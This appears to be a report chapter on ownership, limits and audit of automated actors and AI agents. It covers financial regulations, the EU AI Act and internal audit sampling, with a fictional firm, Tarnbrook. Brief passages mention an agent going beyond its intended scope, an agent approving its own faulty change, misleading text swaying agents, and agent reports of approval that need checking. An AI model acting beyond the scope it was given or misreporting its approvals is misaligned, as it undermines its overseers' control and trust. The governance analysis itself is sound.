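Tarnbrook chose its owners, limits and records itself. Regulators require parts of this arrangement, mostly from financial firms and mostly under rules that predate AI agents. Some rules require a firm to document its procedures and limits, while others hold a named person accountable for part of the business. There is plenty of official advice on AI agents but little binding law, and the EU's main duties will not apply before December 2027.

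### Limits that must stop an order

Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule that Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires firms to build limits into their systems. The SEC adopted it in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, or that let customers trade there through them. According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, the rule is meant to manage the risks of fast automated trading. The rule was also meant to end "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reach the exchange without passing through the broker's checks.

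A broker must "establish, document, and maintain" its controls and keep a written description of them. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the firm must reasonably design them to do the following, among other things:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates
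- restrict trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has approved beforehand
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

Like parts of the cleanup script's authority boundary, these requirements include a size limit, a decision about who may act, and people who receive the information they need to check. The word "reject" matters most, because a limit that is only written in a policy document or shown on a monitoring screen does not block actions that exceed it.

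The broker must also keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with one exception. It may assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better. To do so, it must review the customer thoroughly and have a written contract, and it remains responsible for the whole system. A firm that lets a vendor's agent do some of its checking could sensibly adopt the same principle.

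At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply and that the review took place, so one identifiable person signs for the whole system. But the rule doesn't require a list of automated actors or an owner for each, so a broker could have a signed certificate and a forgotten program on its servers, as Knight did.

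### An owner on record for every asset

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals more directly with missing owners. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial firms in the EU. If Tarnbrook held a full EU payments licence, DORA would have applied to it on the night it lost the evidence archive.

The European Commission set out DORA's detailed requirements in technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774. DORA treats software as an asset, so even a ten-line script needs a record. The table compares some of these requirements with what Tarnbrook had at the time.

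| What the standards require | What Tarnbrook had in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A record of each asset, including its owner | The name of an engineer who had left |
| A record of the links and dependencies between assets | Nothing connecting the archive to the script |
| Independence between those who approve a change and those who request or make it | A colleague who copied the engineer's permissions, and no reviewer |
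| Access limited to what the work needs, with regular reviews | Permission to delete any volume, which nobody had reviewed |
| Job schedules that take account of dependencies between systems | A nightly job that took no account of the archive |

The dependency record is the one most likely to have saved the archive, because someone filling it in would have had to ask what else acted on those disks. The standards also let a firm make emergency changes quickly, provided it has safeguards at the time and documents, reassesses and approves the changes afterwards. Tarnbrook's override for expired records follows the same pattern.

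The standards require a firm to identify the owner, but it could probably comply by naming someone who can't pause the software. It is also unclear whether each nightly run of an approved script counts as a change. The change rules cover alterations to software, hardware, systems and security settings, so they clearly apply to a new version of the script but less clearly to the eleven deletions the script made. The rules on job schedules and access fit those deletions better.

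DORA's standards require independence between the functions that approve changes and those that request or make them. This requirement is harder to apply when one AI agent writes a change, another approves it, and the same team configured both. The agents hardly look independent, but a firm might argue that the approving agent applies rules written by the firm's security team. If so, the security team's control over those rules would matter more than the number of agents.

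Under DORA, a firm's management body, usually the board, bears ultimate responsibility for managing its technology risk. National supervisors can penalize individual members if national law makes them responsible for a breach. Unlike DORA, the UK's rules for bankers start by identifying the senior person responsible for each system.

### Senior managers in the UK

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for UK banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most investment firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how those responsibilities fit together. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' rules. If they don't, the regulators can fine them personally. A UK firm licensed only for payments, as Tarnbrook might be, has generally been outside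 the regime.

The clearest example involving technology is the fine on Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found that he had failed to take reasonable steps before TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018.

TSB had been renting its systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for it in 2015, TSB decided to move to a version of Sabadell's platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build and run it, with help from their own suppliers. TSB made the main move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected all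 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The direct causes were largely faults in configuration, capacity and coding.

TSB's records left little doubt about who was accountable for the migration. Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. The risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability or poor outcomes for customers. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the split was documented, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

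The PRA therefore had to decide whether Abarca had done enough. On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. SABIS noted that some tests were unfinished and referred to confirmations it had received, or expected to receive, from its critical suppliers. Those suppliers' statements contained caveats. In a memo recommending that TSB go ahead, Abarca then attested that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on its letter. His attestation was one paragraph long. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers either.

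The PRA objected that the letter and the confirmations behind it were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" and did not establish what SABIS and its suppliers had finished. SABIS completed the outstanding tests on 17 April, before the move, but Abarca never obtained a further formal assurance. He also had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

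TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, and each of these smaller launches had problems. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to deliver in response. The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

He had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and the bank had always intended to wait until the platform was ready. It did not portray him as reckless and made no finding of dishonesty or of a deliberate breach.

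The PRA calculated the fine from his income in the tax year before the breach ended.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Relevant annual income | £777,356.86 |
| 15% of it, for the seriousness of the breach | £116,600 |
| After a 30% discount for settling early | £81,620 |

His fine was about 10.5% of his annual income. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England.

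The case concerns a bank's supplier, not an automated actor, but the failure resembles ritual review. SABIS's suppliers assured SABIS, SABIS assured Abarca, and Abarca assured the bank, with each assurance resting on the one before it. The PRA responded that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities. It would presumably say the same to a senior manager who relied on an AI vendor's statement that its agent was safe to run.

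It is less certain how far down a firm the regime reaches. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that the PRA had criticized Abarca for his own conduct, particularly how he gave assurance to the board. It wondered whether a later case might hold a senior manager liable for the failings of people who report to them. A script that nobody owns is even further removed from the manager's own conduct. The most plausible charge would be that the manager never took reasonable steps to find out what automation the firm was running. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal has tested the PRA's reasoning in his case.

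The regime makes no separate provision for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its rules apply to firms that use AI, including the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. Abarca's case depended on what level of assurance was expected, which is harder to determine for a system whose behaviour a vendor can change without notice.

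### Owners for government AI in Australia

Australia's federal *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, the second version of which took effect in December 2025, requires each agency to have accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the policy. Each use of AI within the policy's scope must also have an accountable owner, and the agency must keep a register of those uses. The policy binds most federal agencies, but it is not a statute and does not apply to private firms.

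A single registered use of AI can involve several automated actors. An agency might register "sorting incoming applications" as one use and run six agents to do it. The use-case owner would know why the agents exist but might be unable to stop any of them. To avoid this, an agency should link each register entry to the agents and service accounts behind it.

### Does it help to name a person?

The case for personal accountability is mainly about incentives. Fining the chief information officer penalizes someone who could have asked for better evidence, while a fine on the bank falls on shareholders, who had no say in whether anyone read SABIS's letter closely. The officer also knew before the migration that he was responsible for its risks, which gave him a reason to ask. Thompson's proposal to designate overseers in advance relies on the same incentive, and a written statement of responsibilities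 is one way to carry it out.

Naming people in advance also helps others learn from a failure. Unlike the SEC's order against Knight, the PRA's notice shows which duties one person held and which he neglected. Other chief information officers can learn specific lessons from it, such as the need to reassess a supplier after a series of faulty launches.

Abarca does not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone very well. He had considerable control, as he had shown by helping to postpone the migration, whereas Tarnbrook's on-call engineer had almost none. Critics worry about scapegoats, and singling out one executive may still seem unfair because many people contributed to TSB's failure, including SABIS's engineers and suppliers. The memo that recommended the move also contained opinions from the bank's risk and internal audit functions.

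The reasonable-steps test gives managers some protection because a bad outcome is not enough for a fine, but hindsight can still affect how regulators judge a manager's decisions. Regulators rarely examine a supplier's letter after a smooth migration, and if TSB's migration had gone well, few people would have cared that Abarca summarized the letter in one paragraph. A manager can reduce this risk by recording what they knew at the time and why they thought it was sufficient.

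The other main objection is that personal liability produces defensive paperwork. If a regulator punishes one person for lacking assurance, others may collect more letters and signatures instead of looking for faults. TSB already had confirmations from suppliers, a letter from SABIS and an attestation from Abarca, and none prevented the failure.

That is a poor defence under the PRA's reasoning, which gave little weight to statements of intention. Any owner's statement is more useful if it reports facts that somebody can check. If Tarnbrook asks the platform team's lead for a quarterly statement about the cleanup script, it should ask for facts such as "On 3 November we deleted a test volume and restored it from its snapshot in 12 minutes", rather than expectations such as "The snapshot rule should protect all deleted volumes".

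There is little evidence that shows whether personal accountability prevents failures. Macfarlanes cited an FCA response showing 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, and expected more fines over the following one to two years. That count doesn't measure how many outages the threat of investigation has prevented. On balance, naming a senior person seems worthwhile where that person has the power, information and time to act, because otherwise the firm finds out only after a failure that nobody had them. The argument is much weaker for junior staff, although a firm in a hurry is most likely to name them.

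### Official advice on AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, discusses AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. Three of the risks it lists correspond closely to an accountability gap: agents may act without a person's validation and approval, they may go beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority", and the results of their multi-step work can be difficult to trace or explain (FINRA, 2025).

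The words "actual or intended" cover two different failures. PocketOS's agent stayed within its token's permissions but exceeded what the founder had intended. A firm that checks an agent's actions only against its technical permissions would miss this kind of failure.

FINRA suggests that firms exploring AI agents consider how to monitor their access to systems, where to put a person in the process, how to track their actions and decisions, and how to restrict what they do. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when. Its suggestions for agents do not include naming an owner for each one, although it lists "clear accountability" among the good practices it has seen in firms' technology governance more broadly. It also lists keeping an inventory of vendors' software, with version numbers, and withdrawing a vendor's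 access when the relationship ends.

FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements and that firms need not adopt any practice that goes beyond existing rules. Its existing Rule 3110 still requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever technology it uses. A broker whose agent placed unauthorized trades could not defend itself by saying that the advice on agents was optional. A regulator might use that advice to argue that the risk was well known.

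FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI among its members was summarizing documents and extracting information from them, which doesn't change anything in a running system. Agents may therefore still have been a minor part of brokers' work at the time.

Singapore's government has published a whole framework on the subject. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued in January 2026 and updated in May, is voluntary and addresses any organization that deploys agents. It has four parts:

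1. Assess the risks before deployment and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing responsibilities clearly and choosing the points at which a person must approve an action.
3. Use technical controls, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.
4. Give the people who use the agent enough information and training to use it responsibly.

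This is close to what Tarnbrook did with its storage agent. The framework puts limits before approvals, which seems the right order because people are poor at catching dangerous commands when they review them one at a time. Its second part also covers parties outside the firm, since the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the customer may each control a different safeguard.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center asked for comments on how existing standards could identify an agent, control what it may do and link its actions to a person's authority. Delegated tokens are meant to solve these problems. The concept paper only proposes a project, so it contains no requirements for firms to comply with. If the work leads to a practical guide,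 auditors and customers may well start to treat that guide as standard practice.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work.

Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The version on activeMind.legal includes a requirement for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For the cleanup script, a safe state would mean stopping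 between deletions, with the snapshot complete.

The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that responsibility for this problem is divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many outputs a person reviews in an hour. A warning in a manual could satisfy the provider's duty without helping a reviewer who has 120 approvals waiting.

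Deployers' duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official page with the full text, lists several that matter here.

| Duty | What it would mean for a firm |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A service account or another AI agent cannot fill the role |
| Use the system according to its instructions and monitor it | Someone has to read the instructions and watch for departures from them |
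| Suspend the system if it may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | Someone needs the power to stop it without a long debate |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the firm controls them | A shorter default setting has to be changed |

GitHub's 180-day audit log, for example, would fall a few days short of six months if the duty applied to it.

The first duty resembles Jarmak's test of whether an overseer has authority, access, tooling and time. Article 26 mentions authority directly, and "support" could be read to include the rest. Many firms may be meeting this duty in their documents but not in practice. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether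 anyone on it can stop the system or has ever tried.

Overseeing a system also differs from owning it. Article 26 requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and intervene, but it doesn't require a named person to answer for the decision to use the system or for how broad its permissions are. A firm could assign a well-trained overseer and still give the agent far too much access.

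If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial firm, complying with that law counts as fulfilling the AI Act's duty to monitor. The firm keeps the logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. DORA and related rules will probably matter more in the firm's daily work than the AI Act.

### When the duties apply, and to which tools

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the problem to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

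- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, essential services and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use by the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear how this will work for agents. A vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year, and firms will probably disagree with regulators about which replacements count as significant. A firm that has not recorded its agent's configuration would struggle to show whether a change was significant.

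Many tools that run computer systems will never be high-risk. Annex III covers AI in critical infrastructure only if it is intended as a safety component. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the sectors as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus further narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system does not qualify if its users rely on it solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimization, service efficiency or automation, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever its label.

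The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make a similar distinction. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the guidelines exclude tools that only optimize performance or cost and tools used only for cybersecurity. They include systems that prevent physical harm or that supervise another system with a safety function. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and open to updating, so the treatment of borderline cases may change.

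| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's cleanup script | Outside the Act, because it follows fixed rules that a person wrote and is not AI |
| Tarnbrook's storage agent | AI, but not high-risk while it only manages disks |
| An agent that restarts servers controlling a city's water supply | Possibly high-risk, if its failure could endanger people |
| An agent that ranks job applicants | Probably high-risk, because employment is a listed area |

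On this reading, Articles 14 and 26 would not clearly have covered Kiro at Amazon or the coding agent at PocketOS, even if the articles had been in force. The Omnibus regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine, but that entry places no duty on a firm that runs an agent.

A system's classification depends on its purpose, so it can change even if the software doesn't. If Tarnbrook's managers began using the storage agent to compare engineers' performance, the agent could fall into the employment category. The IAPP article recommends an approved note explaining why each system is or isn't high-risk, because most teams have only an unwritten opinion. Tarnbrook could add the decision and the name of whoever made it to the agent's ownership record, and reconsider the decision whenever the agent's stated purpose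 changes.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must record | Who answers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar system | Controls, supervisory procedures, yearly reviews and certificates | The firm, with the chief executive certifying compliance | Yes |
| DORA and its technical standards | Most financial firms in the EU | Assets and their owners, dependencies, changes and access rules | The management body | Yes, since January 2025 |
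| UK Senior Managers regime | Banks, insurers, most investment firms and their senior managers | Each senior manager's responsibilities | The named manager, for failing to take reasonable steps, and the firm for its own breaches | Yes |
| Australian government AI policy | Most federal agencies | A register of AI uses | Accountable officials and use-case owners | On agencies, as government policy |
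| FINRA's 2026 report | Nobody; it advises US brokers | Nothing new; it suggests logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | The firm, under existing supervision rules | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody; it advises organizations that deploy agents | Nothing; it suggests a clear division of responsibilities | The organization and the people it designates | No |
| NIST's concept paper | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | No |
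| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | The oversight measures that deployers should carry out | The provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The deployer, which must assign people to oversee the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

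## How internal audit tests for the gap

Regulators usually look closely at a firm's automation after something has gone wrong, but internal auditors can look earlier because they work for the firm and plan what to examine. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), issued by the profession's international body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), define internal auditing as an independent, objective service that provides assurance and advice. To give assurance, auditors compare an activity with stated criteria and report how well it meets them.

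### Who the auditors answer to

An audit is of little use if the managers being audited can cut the auditors' budget or rewrite their report. The IIA therefore wants the head of internal audit to report directly to the board, which also authorizes appointing and removing that person. For everyday administration, the head of audit can report to an executive, preferably the chief executive. If that executive were Tarnbrook's head of engineering, an audit of the cleanup script would not be independent.

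Small firms often have a different problem, which is that only the auditor knows much about controls. If Tarnbrook had asked its head of internal audit to run the ownership project for six months, the IIA's standards would have required that any assurance about the project during those months and the next 12 come from an independent outsider.

In the IIA's Three Lines Model, as summarised by IIA-Australia (2026), the first line runs the business and owns its risks, the second monitors those risks, and the third, internal audit, gives assurance that the firm is managing them. Only the third is independent of line management. The IIA replaced its paper on the model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the new version keeps the core structure and expands on accountability and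 independence.

At Tarnbrook, the platform team is in the first line and the security team, which owns the nightly rules, is in the second. The new statement encourages the three lines to rely on one another's work where appropriate, but the auditors should test whether the nightly rules work before relying on them. Copying the results into their report without testing the rules would save time, but the auditors would be vouching for a check they had not verified.

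### Guidance on auditing AI agents

The most detailed recent guidance comes from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, including the IIA. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies its general 2013 framework for internal control to generative AI, including agents. For much of the paper's advice on owners and limits, an auditor can ask to see evidence that the organization has followed it.

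| COSO's advice | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|
| Each AI tool has a named owner with the authority to change it | A demonstration by the owner |
| The owner's authority, the tool's scope and the route for escalating problems are in writing | The ownership record |
| The firm lists its uses of AI and searches periodically for unofficial ones | The date of the last search and the systems it covered |
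| Several parties approve changes to an agent's settings | The last few changes and the names of the approvers |
| People who configure an AI tool do not also approve its output | A list of the logins that can do each |

COSO also suggests measuring the percentage of monitoring rules that have an owner and a review date, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

COSO's 2026 guide excludes automation that follows fixed rules, which COSO covers in an earlier publication on software robots. The 2026 guide covers Tarnbrook's storage agent but not the cleanup script that destroyed the evidence archive, so a firm that planned its audit from that guide alone could skip the script.

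KPMG (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from guidance like this, which helps firms apply them. An auditor can't fault a firm simply for departing from the guide, but can use it to help define good practice.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, published the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework in February 2026. ISACA says that auditors who hold its CISA qualification must follow the framework. The new edition updates the guidance on choosing and evaluating samples.

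*Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026), published in ISACA's journal, notes that firms using agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval for high-impact actions, logs of agent activity, and role-based permissions. An auditor who only confirmed that these controls exist could pass a firm whose approvers have no time to read the requests.

Many auditors are probably at an early stage with agents. In the description of its webinar *Agentic AI* (2026), the IIA tells them it is "not too early to begin thinking" about the subject, even if agents aren't in their 2026 plan.

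### Stating the control

Auditors call the desired state of an activity the criterion and its actual state the condition. A finding is a gap between the two, so auditors need a criterion before they can report a finding.

In 2025 Tarnbrook had no rule that automated actors must have owners, only a request to enter them in the catalogue. A manager could have correctly argued that nobody had broken a rule. When a firm's own criteria are inadequate, the IIA's standards require auditors to identify better ones in discussion with the board or senior management. The auditors can draw on laws, industry frameworks and established practices, including unwritten practices.

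The criterion also has to be specific. Two auditors could test "automation should have appropriate ownership" and reach opposite conclusions. Tarnbrook's auditors and its head of engineering agree on this control instead:

> Every automated actor that can change a live system has an owner who works at the firm and an authority boundary whose review date has not passed. Its account cannot act outside that boundary.

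They also agree how many exceptions the firm can tolerate, because this is hard to discuss calmly once the results are in. The firm tolerates none for actors that can delete data or change access rights, and fewer than 5% for the rest.

### Is the list complete?

The auditors export the data from the scheduler, the login directory and the cloud account themselves, rather than starting from the catalogue or even the platform team's newer list of 240 actors. If an administrator has to run the export, an auditor watches and reads the query, because a filter such as "active accounts only" could leave out a job that runs once a year.

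The auditors then pick 30 recent changes from the cloud provider's log and trace each one to an actor on their list. They start from the log because this can reveal actors missing from the list. Picking 30 actors from the list and looking for them in the systems would only confirm that those entries were real.

Their list also has 240 actors, 60 of which are not in the catalogue. Suppose they had skipped this work and drawn a random sample of 25 from the 180 actors in the catalogue.

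| | Sample of 25 from the catalogue | All 240 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered, with no owner | 0, whatever the sample | 60 |
| Owner has left | About 4 | 27 |
| Permissions beyond the stated limits | About 4 | 30 |
| Total exceptions | About 8 | 117 |

The auditors would have estimated from eight exceptions in 25 that about 57 of the 180 catalogued actors failed. That estimate is correct for the catalogue but is less than half the true total. Even testing all 180 would have missed the 60 unregistered actors.

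Checking all 240 is practical because a program can do most of the comparison. The IIA encourages auditors to use software that tests every item instead of a sample. Auditors still have to sample where a person must judge each item.

### Would the control work if everyone followed it?

A control can fail because people don't follow it or because it would not work even if they did. Auditors test the design first because there is little point in measuring how closely people follow a rule that can't prevent the problem.

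Tarnbrook's old catalogue is a good example of a control that people followed and that still failed. All 180 entries had a name. To see why it failed, the auditors take one actor and follow it through the process from the beginning, which they call a walk-through. For the cleanup script, they find that:

1. In 2022 no procedure required anyone to compare the service account's permissions with what the script needed.
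2. In 2023 the scheduler would have run the script even without a catalogue entry.
3. In 2024 the personnel department closed the engineer's own logins, but nothing prompted anyone to look for automation under her name.
4. In 2025 no step in setting up the evidence archive led the disputes team to the catalogue.

The nightly rules address the third problem and part of the first. The auditors also test the rules' design and notice that the platform team's lead wrote and approved the cleanup script's limits. The lead could raise the limit from five volumes a night to fifty without anyone else's agreement.

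In a COSO example, an AI agent matches accounting entries and posts them automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval by more than one party, logged evidence, and a sample check afterwards. Tarnbrook could similarly require the security team's approval for changes that widen an actor's limits. Requiring it for every change would be excessive, since a lead who lowers a limit is unlikely to do much harm.

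### Did it work in practice?

The auditors next test whether the control operated throughout the period under review. For an automated check, they submit one bad record for each rule and confirm that the pipeline rejects it. One record per rule is enough because the software applies the same rule to every case. They then read the history of changes to the rules, because a test in December would not reveal that somebody had relaxed a rule in October and restored it in November.

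Auditors need a larger sample to test controls that depend on people, because people are less consistent than software. Tarnbrook's reviewers individually approve about 30 actions a day, or about 1,200 in 40 working days. Each approval has a note that records a specific fact, such as the name of the person who confirmed that a disk was no longer needed. To check that note, the auditors would have to call the person, so they can't check all 1,200.

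Auditors can calculate how many approvals to check. If 5% of the approvals were faulty, one picked at random would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that 59 were all sound would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. So if the auditors check 59 at random and find no exceptions, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the approvals were faulty. Checking 58 would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

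A stricter tolerance requires a much larger sample.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Items needed, with no exceptions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

This calculation assumes that the population is large compared with the sample. In a population of only 240, a sample of 52 would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 5%, so using 59 is slightly cautious. The calculation also assumes that the auditors choose at random, so it would not be valid if the platform team picked the 59 approvals.

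If one of the 59 approvals is faulty, the auditors can say only that the failure rate is below about 8%, rather than 5%. If they had planned a sample of 93 from the start, they could still have supported the 5% claim with one exception. But they shouldn't add 34 more approvals after finding an exception in the first 59, because that raises the risk of wrongly passing the control from about 5% to about 7.5%.

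A clean sample may also miss serious faults. If auditors conclude from it that fewer than 5% of 1,200 approvals are faulty, as many as 59 could still be faulty, and one of those might be for the deletion of a live database. The auditors should therefore test every approval in the most dangerous category and sample the rest.

COSO expects the meaning of "control failure" to change for generative AI because its output varies. A firm might set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. Ranges seem sensible for the quality of an agent's work, such as how often Tarnbrook's storage agent chooses a disk of the wrong size. They are less suitable for ownership and permissions, because an agent either has an owner or doesn't, however much its output varies.

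### Weighing the evidence

Azarang notes that auditing standards treat what staff say as weak evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting records or repeating the work themselves. This is a good rule because even honest staff can be mistaken. In 2025, Tarnbrook's engineers would have said, and believed, that the cleanup script deleted only rubbish.

Under the IIA's standards, evidence is more reliable if an auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, if other evidence supports it, or if it comes from a well-controlled system. Suppose the auditors want to know whether the platform team's lead can stop the cleanup script. The evidence they might collect appears below, from weakest to strongest.

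| Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The lead says so | The lead may never have tried |
| A written procedure explains how | The procedure may be out of date |
| A log shows that the lead paused the script in October | The lead's permissions may have changed since |
| An auditor watches the lead pause it | The screen may show "paused" while a run continues |
| The auditor also checks the cloud provider's log and finds no further commands | The lead may be unreachable at two in the morning |

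Even the last of these leaves some doubt, so the auditors have to decide when they have enough evidence. Under the IIA's test, they have enough if another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion.

Auditors can also question an AI agent, but its answer is at best another explanation to check. COSO advises treating generative AI output as a claim that needs validation. If an agent reports that it had approval for a deletion, the auditor should look for the approval itself, timestamped before the deletion.

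The same caution applies when managers use an AI tool to check work. For controls over financial reporting, COSO distinguishes relying on AI from using it. If an AI tool matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them based only on the tool's output, the firm is relying on the tool. If the manager also repeats the matching for a sample and records the result, the firm is only using it. A firm that relies on the tool must keep a record of the tool's instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. By analogy, a person who approves a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong is relying on AI, so auditors should ask for the same records.

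Sometimes there is no record at all. According to Azarang, auditing standards treat undocumented work as work not done. This can be unfair to a careful reviewer who wrote nothing down. But auditors can't give assurance about a check they can't confirm, and the IIA requires them to consider whether the missing evidence is itself a finding. For example, if a platform has already deleted the approvals from the period under review, the finding would be that the firm doesn't keep them long enough.

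### When one agent writes, approves and deploys

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that nobody can complete it alone. In a traditional firm, one programmer writes a change and another approves it. The approver may notice a mistake, and a dishonest programmer would need an accomplice.

If a single AI agent writes, approves and deploys a change, both protections are gone. A misunderstanding that leads the agent to write a faulty change may also lead it to approve that change. Misleading text in a document could likewise affect both the writing and the approval.

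Using several agents doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose Tarnbrook had set up its pipeline for small changes like this:

| Step | Who or what does it | Who can edit its instructions or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change | Coding agent | Platform team |
| Approve it | Review agent | Platform team |
| Deploy it | Pipeline | Platform team |

An auditor should ask whether one person, acting alone, could get an unreviewed change into the live system. Here, any engineer on the platform team could do so by telling the coding agent to make a change and the review agent to accept it. A report that compared account names would not show this conflict, because there are three separate service accounts.

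Tarnbrook could fix this by giving the security team control of the review agent's instructions and the pipeline's approval rule. COSO accepts that an independent validation step can be automated, so a person need not read every small change. It also suggests comparing the output of independent models. That should catch some errors, but two models can miss the same error, and a change that could destroy data still needs a person's approval.

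Agents can create conflicts when they assign work. COSO's guide warns about AI tools that route work in ways that break the separation of duties. In one example, a tool that assigns audit papers to reviewers sends a control-testing project to a junior employee because someone had tagged that person's expertise incorrectly. A tool like this could also send a change for approval to the engineer who requested it.

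Auditors can test the separation of duties by comparing the requester, author and approver of every deployment in the audit period, and confirming that each approval came after the tests it relied on. They can also submit a harmless change with an obvious fault and see which step, if any, stops it.

### The finding in full

The IIA suggests that a written finding include the criterion, the condition, the root cause where possible, and the effect. Auditors also recommend a remedy or agree on one with management. The report must name the people responsible and give a date for each action. This is the main finding from Tarnbrook's audit.

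| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | On 28 September 2026, 117 of the firm's 240 automated actors (49%) failed the control. Sixty were not in the catalogue and had no owner. Another 27 named an owner who had left. The remaining 30 used accounts with permissions beyond their stated limits. Of the 117, 22 can delete data or change access rights. |
| Criterion | Every automated actor that can change a live system has an owner who works at the firm and an authority boundary whose review date has not passed. Its account can do nothing outside that boundary. The head of engineering agreed to this criterion before the audit. |
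| Cause | The scheduler and the cloud account accept automation that is not in the catalogue. The procedure for leavers covers a person's own logins but not the actors they own. Engineers create service accounts by copying existing permissions, and nobody compares these with what the actor needs. |
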